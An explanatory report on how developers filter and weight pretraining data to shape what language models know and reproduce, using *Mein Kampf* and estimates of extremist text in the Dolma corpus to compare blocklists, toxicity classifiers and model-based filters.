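# Filtering and weighting training data to control what a language model knows and repeats

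## What do people control when they choose training data?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, called a corpus. People decide which websites, books and archives go into the corpus, which documents are removed, and how often the remaining ones are used in training. Later they also write and rate example answers. These choices affect both what the model learns about a subject and what it will openly reproduce. For example, a teacher or content moderator may well need a model that can explain extremist texts (roughly, writing that promotes hostile or violent action against a group or against democratic order, though definitions differ), but will rarely need one that recites them.

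### The stages of training

A language model given the words "The first volume appeared in July" assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At the start of training, these predictions are close to random. The training program compares them with the token that actually follows in the document, say "1925", and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true next token, so it is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Only documents in the corpus cause adjustments, and each copy of a document causes another round of them, so adding, removing or repeating documents changes the model.

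Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and it produces a base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe one case in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, because their employer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data along with its models. They pretrained the Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In a second stage, called "midtraining", they used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering. Finally, they trained the models to handle long documents. The three stages took about 47 days for the larger model.

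A base model continues text, so it will write a plausible continuation of a page from its opening lines but may not answer a question. Post-training trains the base model to respond to requests, and took about nine days for Olmo 3. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones.

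*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as drawing them out in a form that people can use. The stages are not completely distinct, since Olmo 3's midtraining already includes practice instructions and worked reasoning, and post-training can teach new facts. But if this description is broadly right, a developer who wants a model never to have learned something has to change the pretraining corpus.

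### Where people intervene

People first choose the sources. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 76.1 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6 percent and program code about 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied only 0.04 percent, but the team used Wikipedia again in midtraining, where questions and answers generated from it made up 3 percent of the tokens.

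Someone then has to define what is unwanted. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues used a blocklist of spam and adult sites and simple rules against documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English. These filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion without considering what any document argued. Private information in the PDFs was harder to define. A name next to an employer is harmless on a conference paper but private on a bank statement, so annotators worked through kinds of document until the team had a usable rule, which was to ask whether that kind of document was meant for the public to read.

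Extremism is harder still to define. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched an earlier corpus from the same institute using three definitions. The first, from the UK government, centres on threats to other people's rights and to democracy. The second, from the researcher J. M. Berger, centres on hostility towards an out-group. The third, from Alex Schmid, lists traits such as intolerance and a readiness to use political violence. The three searches returned somewhat different sets of documents.

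To apply a definition to billions of documents, developers usually train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to score new text. Labelling those examples takes a good deal of judgment. Olmo 3's quality classifier used collections of answered questions and chatbot conversations as positive examples and ordinary web text as negative ones, so "quality" there means roughly how much a text resembles a helpful answer.

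People must also choose the score at which text is removed. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, tried thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. A stricter filter catches more of the unwanted text (higher recall), but usually a larger share of what it removes is harmless (lower precision).

After filtering, developers set mixture weights, the share of training tokens that each source or topic gets. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models on different mixes, measured how well each predicted the right answers on a set of tests, and calculated the best mix from the results. This mix heavily favoured science and software. The team also weighted documents by quality within each topic. In one example, this weighting removes the lowest-scoring 40 percent of documents and includes each of the top 5 percent seven times.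 Because the shares must add up to 100 percent, giving more to science leaves less for other material, possibly political and historical writing, without anyone having considered whether that material should be reduced.

The last point of intervention is post-training, where annotators write model answers or pick the better of two. In a common version, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the language model. Developers can instead write principles and have a model judge answers against them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare post-training with other controls by how deeply each affects the model. They call the effect of filtering pretraining data "fundamental" and that of post-training "persistent", though further training can undo the effect of post-training. They call controls that operate only while the model is running "superficial",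 such as hidden instructions or a separate program that blocks outputs. Deeper interventions also cost more, so fewer people can use them.

### Knowing, recognising, reciting, imitating

"Depth" is still too coarse a measure, because a model can do several distinct things with a text. It can know facts about the text, recognise it or writing of the same kind when a user supplies a passage, recite it word for word or nearly so, and imitate its style in new writing.

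Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, make three of these distinctions under other names: factual, verbatim and stylistic memorization. They invented events that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, and generated news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about them. They then trained existing models further on a mix of 5 percent invented text and 95 percent ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about the invented facts. Models trained on the varied documents improved most, and those trained on bare, structured lists of the facts improved least, even though they had memorized the lists almost perfectly.

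That is decent evidence that reciting a text and knowing its facts can occur separately. But there were far fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list more often, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Scores also rose on questions about invented events that the models had never read about, so some of the gain must have come from familiarity with what these documents are generally like. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that they could not cleanly divide facts from style.

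Recitation is the easiest of the four to measure. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) took passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so even at 90 percent per token it is only about 0.5 percent. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was 0.1 percent or more, which a model almost never reaches without having memorised the passage.

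Including a book in the training data does not determine whether a model will memorise it. Across 200 books and 14 models, most models had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984*, and it produced a near-perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book when given the first few words. In *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model, the developers planted book passages in the training data up to 128 times each, changed the training objective to discourage memorisation, and found no recitation.

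Researchers were testing for imitation as early as 2019. For the OpenAI report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), they fine-tuned copies of a model on manifestos and speeches from four ideologies to test whether each copy would write new text consistent with its sources. They were concerned about new propaganda with more variety than the originals, which a check for copied passages would miss.

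In recognition, unlike the other three, the model has the text in front of it and only has to judge it. Nikolaev and Mattheis tested this by giving models a definition and a document and asking whether the document fitted the definition. The answers varied with the definition and the model, and the models flagged some news reports about extremists. Adler reports in *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six leading commercial models and found uneven ability to identify extremist content.

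### One book: *Mein Kampf*

Adolf Hitler wrote *Mein Kampf* ("My Struggle") while in prison in 1924. The first volume appeared in July 1925 and the second in December 1926. An entry on the book from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, lists its main themes as the superiority of an "Aryan race", a plan for that race to rule the world, and the guilt of the Jews as the world's destroyers. According to a review in the New Statesman (2025), the first printing of 10,000 copies had almost sold out by the end of 1925, and a cheaper one-volume edition published in 1930 sold 228,000 copies by the end of 1932, as the Nazi party became the largest in the German parliament.

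A model could learn all of those facts from the entry and the review, without a page of the book. From several history books it could learn much more, including how the book influenced people after Hitler wrote it. But it could not produce the text of the third chapter without training on the wording, usually many times. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* says this requires "a non-trivial amount of repetitions", and the experiments in *Hubble* (2025) link the risk of memorization to how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

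The text of *Mein Kampf* is easy to find. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Holocaust Encyclopedia mentions electronic editions in various languages. Bahners (2017) recounts in *An Unnecessary Undertaking?* that the Bavarian state's copyright expired at the end of 2015, and that the Institute of Contemporary History in Munich published a critical edition of almost 2,000 pages with more than 3,500 annotations on 8 January 2016. The institute describes its commentary as a "framing" that exposes the distortions in the original. It has since put the edition online for free. Its director explained in The Forward's *German scholars make their best-selling annotated version of Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' available* that the internet was already full of versions "from very dubious sources".

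A program that collects web pages may pick up the same sentences both with and without a rebuttal attached. Routine filters can then unintentionally change the proportion of each. Olmo 3's rules, for example, kept only English web pages. Such a rule would discard the annotated Munich edition, which is in German, and keep an unannotated English translation unless another filter removed it.

The table lists the effects one would expect from five ways of handling the book, based only on how training works and not on experiments.

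| What developers do | Know about it | Recognise it | Recite it | Imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every copy, keep the histories | Mostly intact | Probably intact | Only passages that histories quote | Weaker, unless similar writing remains |
| Remove every document that names the book | Mostly gone | Weaker | Only untitled excerpts | Little change if similar writing remains |
| Give histories and encyclopedias more weight | Stronger | Perhaps stronger | Quoted passages more likely | Little change |
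| Keep only the annotated edition | Stronger | Probably stronger | Still possible | Unclear |
| Train the model to decline requests for the text | Intact | Intact | Withheld, still stored | Withheld if the training covers it |

The hedged entries matter most to developers. A model trained on little extremist writing may not recognize it when a user supplies some, and Rathi and Radford take seriously the worry that a model has to know about something to respond to it properly. Removing one famous book may also do little to reduce imitation if its admirers' writings stay in the corpus. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove as much extremist text as they can or keep it with proper context. To choose between those policies, developers need evidence about which of the four abilities each intervention changes.

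## How much extremist text is in training data?

About 1 document in every 2,000 in Dolma, a large public training corpus, contains extremist narratives or hate speech, according to a study Nikolaev and Mattheis published in August 2026. The rate is low, but Dolma has more than 4 billion documents, so the total would be around 2 million. Both figures come from a random sample, two rounds of automatic classification and one expert's reading of 30 texts, and each step adds some uncertainty.

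The Allen Institute for AI built the Dolma dataset for the Olmo models that preceded Olmo 3. It holds three trillion tokens of English, most of them from Common Crawl, with smaller amounts from Reddit, code, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues concede in *Dolma* (2024) that nobody could inspect all of it by hand.

They had already removed some hateful text. The team used a classifier trained on abusive online comments to score each sentence of the web pages, then deleted sentences that scored above a threshold. This removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text, while a much stricter threshold would have removed 29 to 35 percent. Small models trained on the stricter version generally did better on tests, but the team needed to keep more tokens. Soldaini (2023), in *Ai2 Dolma*, says the team also wanted to avoid deleting harmless informal writing.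 Because a filter like this detects abusive sentences, a calmly worded argument for expelling a minority could pass it intact.

### Three definitions, four models

Nikolaev and Mattheis drew 200,000 documents at random from all of Dolma. They took this method from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), an earlier study that Nikolaev co-wrote. Four language models then checked each document against each of the three definitions of extremism, with instructions to judge only the content and ignore who wrote it or where it appeared.

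The definitions differ in breadth as well as focus. The UK government's definition requires an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance", but also covers helping others to attack rights or democracy. In Berger's definition, hostile action against an out-group can be anything from verbal attacks to genocide. Schmid's list of traits applies to political expression outside the moderate mainstream, usually from the far left or far right.

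Each model also checked whether a document fitted any of the three, using a combined prompt. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, then rechecked every flagged document with the combined prompt. The table shows how many documents each model flagged, with the number that GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets.

| Model | UK government | Berger | Schmid | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
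| Llama 3.3 70B | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |

For a single definition, the first count ranges from 195 to 1,356, a sevenfold difference on the same 200,000 documents. After the recheck, it ranges from 150 to 286. Some of this agreement comes from using the same model and prompt to recheck every list, but the narrower range suggests that false alarms caused much of the original spread.

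Llama produced the most of them, and its answers also contradicted each other. It flagged fewer documents under the combined prompt than under Berger's definition alone, which could not happen if it applied the definitions consistently. It matched 1,356 documents to Berger's definition, then classified a third of those as fitting none of the three definitions. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that Llama is unreliable for this task.

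They rate Qwen 3.5 as the best compromise, partly because its single-definition answers differed from its combined answers by only 3 percent on average, compared with 11 percent for Gemma. But the gaps in their table average about 10 percent for Qwen 3.5, and the 3 percent figure fits Qwen 2.5. The error does not affect the estimate of how common extremist text is, but it removes one reason for preferring Qwen 3.5 to Gemma.

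The choice of definition mattered less than the choice of model. Gemma flagged 195 documents under the UK definition and 205 under Schmid's, with 154 in common, so two very different wordings picked out mostly the same texts. Berger's definition was less predictable, giving the longest list with three of the models and the shortest with Qwen 2.5. Nikolaev and Mattheis attribute this to its abstract language about in-groups and out-groups, which leaves more to interpretation, and they recommend it for exploring a corpus rather than for screening one.

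Nikolaev and Mattheis date the UK definition of extremism in their prompt to 2014, which is almost certainly a typing error for 2024. The UK government published a definition with nearly the same wording on 14 March 2024, in *New definition of extremism (2024)*, and lists the definitions it replaced as those of 2011 and 2015.

More importantly, the prompt leaves out the further context in the government's guidance, which the government calls "an essential part of the definition". Under that guidance, lawful protest and debate are not extremism, and "intolerance" means active repression rather than strong dislike. Officials must look first for intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances in six months. The model cannot look for a pattern because it is given one document and told to ignore its author and source. The experiment therefore tested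 a shortened version of the UK definition, which may cover more than the government intends.

### What an expert made of 30 texts

Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. The documents ranged from one paragraph to about four pages. Mattheis read them three times on different days and classified a document as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories.

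| Expert's judgment | UK government | Berger | Schmid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist narratives | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without such narratives | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Not extremist, but problematic as training data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Makes extreme beliefs seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unproblematic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

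Two models had agreed on all 30 texts, but the expert found extremism in a third of them, and extremism or hate speech in just over half. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, two of them calling for violence, and one was left-wing. The definitions differ more in the expert's labels than in the raw counts. Half of the texts found with the UK definition were extremist and none was plain hate speech, while Berger's definition, which includes verbal attacks, found more hate speech than extremism. With only ten texts for each definition, some of these differences could be due to chance.

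Most of the remaining texts are hard for anyone to classify. One presented extreme beliefs as ordinary opinion. Researchers call such texts "borderline" content, and writers often design them to stay within platforms' rules. Four more were violent or bitterly partisan without repeating any extremist narrative. Another four dealt with politics outside Europe and the English-speaking countries, and Mattheis could not judge them without knowing the local situation.

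Turning web pages into a corpus makes extremist text harder to identify. One xenophobic text might have counted as extremist depending on where it first appeared, but the corpus preserves only the words. Some documents were comment threads with several people's posts run together as if one person had written them. Nikolaev and Mattheis worry that a model could pick up extremist ideas from borderline texts even if developers removed every explicitly extremist one, but they did not train a model to test this.

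### From 30 texts to 2 million documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that Dolma, without its program code, has about 2.5 million documents containing extremist narratives or hate speech. They do not state the number they start from, but it must be about 200, since GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 documents from Gemma's combined list and 241 from Qwen 3.5's. The expert's reading suggests that about half of these really contain such material, which leaves about 100 documents in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Nikolaev and Mattheis multiply this rate by roughly 5 billion, the number of documents they give for Dolma without code. They argue that even if they have overcounted tenfold, there would still be hundreds of thousands.

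The corpus seems to be smaller than that. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.37 billion documents, including 210 million files of code. Excluding the code reduces the total to about 4.2 billion and the estimate to about 2.1 million. Counting only the texts the expert called extremist, and not the hate speech, lowers the estimate to about 1.5 million.

Thirty texts is a small sample, but the resulting error is tolerable. Finding 16 relevant texts among 30 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 70 percent for the true share, so the full sample would contain between about 80 and 150 relevant documents instead of 100.

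Checking the claim of "hundreds of thousands" doesn't require any assumptions about the texts that nobody read. The expert confirmed 16 different documents in a random sample of 200,000. If the sample contained no others, Dolma would still contain about 330,000 like them, or between 190,000 and 540,000 allowing for sampling error. This estimate depends on one person's coding, because no second expert read the same texts.

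Documents that the models missed are a bigger problem. Nikolaev and Mattheis did not check any rejected documents, because so few would be extremist that a small sample would tell them little. They therefore call their figure a lower bound. Their table suggests that Gemma missed some extremist documents. GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 documents from Llama's combined list and 217 from Gemma's, so at least 63 of the 280 were not among those confirmed from Gemma's list.

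*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, directly measured how many harmful pages a classifier missed on a related task. Two specialists labeled 491 web pages, and a classifier built on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, found 61 percent of those that promoted hate or violence. If the Dolma classifiers found about the same share, the true number of documents would be around 1.6 times the estimate.

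None of this shows how often a particular text is repeated, which strongly affects whether a model will recite it. Soldaini and colleagues removed exact copies of pages and paragraphs, so the 2 million documents are probably not copies of the same few manifestos, though reworded or partial copies could remain.

### Missing jihadists and scattered websites

None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives, and only one news story was about jihadist terrorists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may have removed such material before any crawler could collect it. Many platforms remove material from organisations on official terrorism lists, which focus largely on jihadist groups. They also acknowledge that the result may simply reflect which websites were included in this corpus.

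Ten extremist texts are too few to show how rare jihadist material is. If one extremist document in ten were jihadist, a random ten would include none about 35 percent of the time. Language probably matters too, because Dolma excludes pages that did not appear to be in English, including any propaganda in Arabic or Urdu. But if jihadist text is scarce mainly because platforms removed it, people who were not thinking about language models did some of the most effective filtering. A model trained on the resulting data would learn about jihadism mostly from news and scholarship, but about right-wing extremism from a good deal of original extremist text.

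Listing the websites that publish extremist text would be a poor way to find the rest. Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up the sources of the texts that the expert had coded as extremist or hate speech. Every text came from a different website, and most of those sites had only one or two documents in the entire sample. Some were white nationalist blogs, and blocking them would remove very little. Others were a foreign policy think tank, a satirical encyclopedia, a service that archives email newsletters, and an archive of leaked chats that journalists had published to expose extremists. Blocking these would remove mostly other material. On message boards, the extremist text was often in the comments.

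Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, was an exception. It had five documents in the sample, which would mean very roughly 100,000 in all of Dolma. Nikolaev and Mattheis think that blocking at least some sites would have been sensible. Dolma's makers had already left out 26,123 Reddit forums that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content.

### Other counts

Journalists had found some of the same sites in training data three years earlier. The Washington Post (2023) worked with the Allen Institute to analyse C4, a corpus that Google made from an April 2019 web crawl and that is part of Dolma. Reporters ranked about 10 million websites by how many tokens each supplied. VDARE, an anti-immigration site associated with white supremacy, ranked 993rd. The white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th, Kiwi Farms 378,986th and the message board 4chan below 4 millionth.

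Google cleaned C4 with a blocklist of 402 English words that included "swastika", yet Washington Post reporters found the word in the dataset more than 72,000 times. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*, an account by two of the journalists, adds that the 1,000 largest sites supplied only 8 percent of the tokens. Most of the text comes from a very large number of small sites, which helps explain why filtering by lists of websites catches so little.

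The Post's analysis showed that such sites were present, but a site's rank is a poor measure of how much extremist text a corpus holds. VDARE, for example, also publishes ordinary news commentary. Counting words has the same weakness at any scale, because a page containing the word "swastika" may well be a history lesson. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built an index that lets researchers search all of a 1.5-terabyte collection of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. They argue that samples can miss rare clusters of toxic pages. When they searched for a rude German phrase from a dictionary of abusive language, the top results included a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling mugs.

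They also cite a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano, who found hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, 40 to 120 times the Dolma rate. The two figures do not really conflict, because Luccioni and Viviano used keywords, covered hate speech in general and examined a raw crawl.

In a newer and much larger count, Mendu and colleagues classified 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and the more recent FineWeb. They separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it. Toxic pages about hate and violence made up 0.2 percent of Common Crawl and 0.3 percent of each of the other two. Topical pages on the same subject made up 1.2 percent of Common Crawl, 2.8 percent of C4 and 3.5 percent of FineWeb.

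A rate of 0.3 percent is about 1 page in 330, six times the Dolma estimate. It covers a wider category, which includes targeted harassment, and no expert read a sample of the flagged pages to correct the total. About a quarter of the hand-labelled pages that the classifier called toxic for hate or violence were not, often because they were news reports.

Even allowing for such errors, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by about six to one in the raw crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. A model can therefore learn a lot about extremism from text that nobody would want to remove. Both kinds of page make up a larger share of the cleaned corpora than of the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues point out that quality filters remove a lot of shopping pages, so news, health and law make up more of what remains.

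These counts are hard to compare because each team chose its own categories and methods. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who releases a corpus publish a standard "data safety report card" with it. The card would show how a sample of the documents scores on a harmfulness scale and how many times phrases from 14 categories of harmful content appear per million tokens.

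Nobody outside the leading AI companies can make such a card for their models, because the companies do not publish their training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on documents found in Dolma, since most of Dolma comes from widely used web collections. It is plausible that the companies collect these documents, but how many they then remove is unknown. The Allen Institute itself has since moved to a newer corpus, Dolma 3, for Olmo 3.

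## How do human judgments become a filter?

Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers judge a small number of texts and build a program that repeats those judgments on the rest. They first define what they want to remove. People or a large model then label examples by that definition, and the developers train a small classifier on the labels. The classifier scores every document, and the developers choose a threshold and remove whatever scores above it. Finally, they read a sample of what the filter removed and kept, and often revise an earlier step.

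That last check can reveal many misrated documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of each document in part of the Dolma 3 corpus, and treated ratings of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7 percent of documents. An audit of 975 documents rated "severe" confirmed 2.7 percent as severe and found 61 percent to be harmless, including safety data sheets and source code.

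### Lists and toxicity scores

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some of these strategies select what to include. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and filtered neither. The OpenWebText corpus was built from pages linked on Reddit whose links had at least three upvotes, so Reddit users selected its contents without knowing it. For the BLOOM model, researchers organised hackathons to list websites worth collecting. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, mentioned no strategy.

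Other strategies exclude text, and the simplest is a word blocklist. A program removes any page or sentence that contains a listed word. This takes almost no computation, but it ignores how the writer uses the word. It removes scholarly pages that quote listed words and misses hateful pages that avoid them. Choosing which words to list also takes some judgment. One team at the AI company Cohere started from a public list of "bad words" and deleted entries such as "asian" and "canadian", because the filter would otherwise have removed pages that merely mentioned groups of people.

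A website blocklist requires just as few resources, but it does little against extremist texts, which are scattered over many sites. Both kinds of list are still common. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters like these, which remove a small amount of harmful text. Some also use a classifier; *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes blocking known malicious websites and then running a small model trained to detect sensitive content.

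A toxicity classifier scores the wording of a whole passage, so it can catch abuse that contains no word on a blocklist. Developers have often used an existing classifier, which applies its makers' definition of toxicity. Perspective, a scoring service from Google, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition suits comment moderation, but it does not cover extremism in polite language. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), many of these classifiers are closed commercial products, so outsiders cannot reproduce the filtering. Google DeepMind filtered training data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography.

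### Scoring a document with a hateful sentence

The Cohere team wanted a filter that responds to a document's views and that developers can adapt to their own definition. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short "trigger phrases", each a sentence typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as white supremacist claims about who hates whom. They attached each phrase to the opening of a document and had a language model calculate how likely the phrase was to come next. If the document is *d* and the phrase consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the log-likelihood is

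log *p*(*t* | *d*) = log *p*(*t*₁ | *d*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *d*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *d*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Each term is the ordinary next-token prediction that the model learned in pretraining. A sentence of racial grievance is extremely improbable after a soup recipe, so the score is a large negative number. The same sentence is much more probable after a white supremacist blog post, even if the post contains no slurs, so the score is closer to zero.

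Ngo and colleagues first applied their word blocklist, then removed every document that scored above −4.0 on any phrase. This shrank the corpus by 3.7 percent. To check the ranking, eleven people at the company read samples and labelled each document as harmful, expository (about a sensitive subject, without promoting harmful views), counterspeech (written to refute such views) or non-harmful. They judged 9.4 percent of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of the rest. So the score does find harmful text, but most of the documents it flagged were not harmful.

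The method has several limitations. The scoring model must be trained on unfiltered text, because it needs examples of the rhetoric to predict it. It also has to be fairly large. A model with 1.5 billion parameters worked, but models with 128 million and 355 million did not reliably find the relevant documents. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, possibly because the corpus contained so much news. The document and the phrase together had to fit into 384 tokens, so the model scored only the beginning of a long page.

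### Large models as judges

Newer models can apply a written definition directly, so developers no longer need to find a sentence that stands in for the idea. Nikolaev and Mattheis, for example, had four models apply their three definitions of extremism. But running a large model on every document takes a lot of compute, so developers usually have it label a sample and then train a small classifier to predict its labels.

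Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process at a very large scale. The company, which releases its models for download, began with 97 billion distinct web documents. Its filter selects for quality rather than safety, but the steps are the same. Staff wrote a prompt telling a strong model how to judge whether a page was worth keeping, then tested the prompt on a small set of pages whose quality was unambiguous. They picked these pages by hand to probe particular mistakes, such as rejecting a well-written document because its subject is taboo, which a quality filter could do to a good history of Nazism.

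The final judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on this set. Kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If half the pages were good and the judge approved half, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean the judge matched the human label on 91 percent of pages. Reflection then had the judge label several hundred thousand documents and trained its small classifier on those labels.

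### A two-stage filter in detail

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail a filter meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train models that know little about biological weapons. As a harmless substitute for knowledge of such weapons, they used the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about topics close to bioweapons research.

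The makers of WMDP-Bio had also released two collections of scientific papers. One has 24,453 papers related to the test, including papers they used to write its questions. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology. The original human judgment was therefore mostly a choice of which papers belonged with the test, and the researchers could build on it without labelling anything by hand.

The researchers needed a first stage that took little compute, because their main corpus had about 410 million documents. A large model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the test-related papers one at a time and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general writing. According to the main text of *Deep Ignorance*, these terms came from all 24,453 papers, but an appendix gives the number as 15,231, which is how many were set aside for training. The model then checked each term separately to confirm that it was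 relevant to biological risk. Finally, the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, keeping only those with at least 40 percent of their occurrences in test-related papers.

This left 6,178 terms. Some are very specific names of viruses and cell lines, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", also appear in many harmless documents. The program therefore escalated only documents with two or more listed terms. About 92 percent of the main corpus passed at this point, leaving roughly 35 million documents to examine further. In tests, the blocklist rarely missed a relevant document, but fewer than half of those it caught in the more varied test set were relevant, so the researchers wanted a second stage.

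The second stage is a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but does not generate it. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article, so they had a model rewrite papers in those forms. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label web pages that the blocklist had escalated.

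| Where the example came from | Related to the test | Not related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections released with the test | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Papers rewritten by a model as lectures, exams or articles | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

Only 37 percent of the examples came directly from the existing collections, and models wrote or labelled the rest.

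The classifier reads a long document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is related to the test. The researchers removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. They chose this low threshold because they preferred removing too much to missing something, and because it removed about 5 percent of the documents in the final phase of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2 percent.

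They also trained models without the second stage, treating every document with two listed terms as unwanted. Their most successful combination used only the blocklist on the main corpus and both stages on the smaller, higher-quality collection for the final phase of training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, notes that the filtering run itself needed no large language model.

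The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 processors. Using both stages throughout added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train the model, and the favoured combination added 0.61 percent. Producing and labelling examples accounted for about two thirds of the 0.83 percent, and running the classifier over the corpus for less than a third. The percentage would probably be lower for a bigger model trained on the same corpus, because filtering the corpus takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model.

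### What would have to change for extremist texts

O'Brien and colleagues think their method would work in other domains, but it relies on the goal being to remove a whole subject. In their biology work, a paper, a lecture and an exam question about the same virus were all equally unwanted. With extremist texts, however, developers usually want to remove hostile writing and keep the scholarship about it, which uses much of the same vocabulary.

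The blocklist would do worst, because a list of movement names, slogans and conspiracy theories would match histories, court reports and news as well as propaganda. Even a blocklist that detected the subject perfectly would remove six useful pages for every harmful one, at the ratio Mendu and colleagues found in a raw web crawl. A real blocklist would also miss some extremist writing, since Nikolaev and Mattheis found that extremist writers mix open hatred with coded language. It could be used as a first stage to select documents for closer review, but it would be a mistake to use it alone, as O'Brien and colleagues did for most of their corpus.

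An extremism classifier would need different training examples from those in *Deep Ignorance*, where the negative examples were mostly papers on general biology and texts on subjects such as economics and law. A classifier trained on manifestos and economics textbooks would probably learn to detect the subject of extremism rather than support for it. To detect support, it would need histories, news reports, satire and counterspeech as negative examples, preferably about the same movements and quoting the same phrases. This distinction is hard even for large models. In the study by Nikolaev and Mattheis, two models flagged a text that argued against extremism and polarisation.

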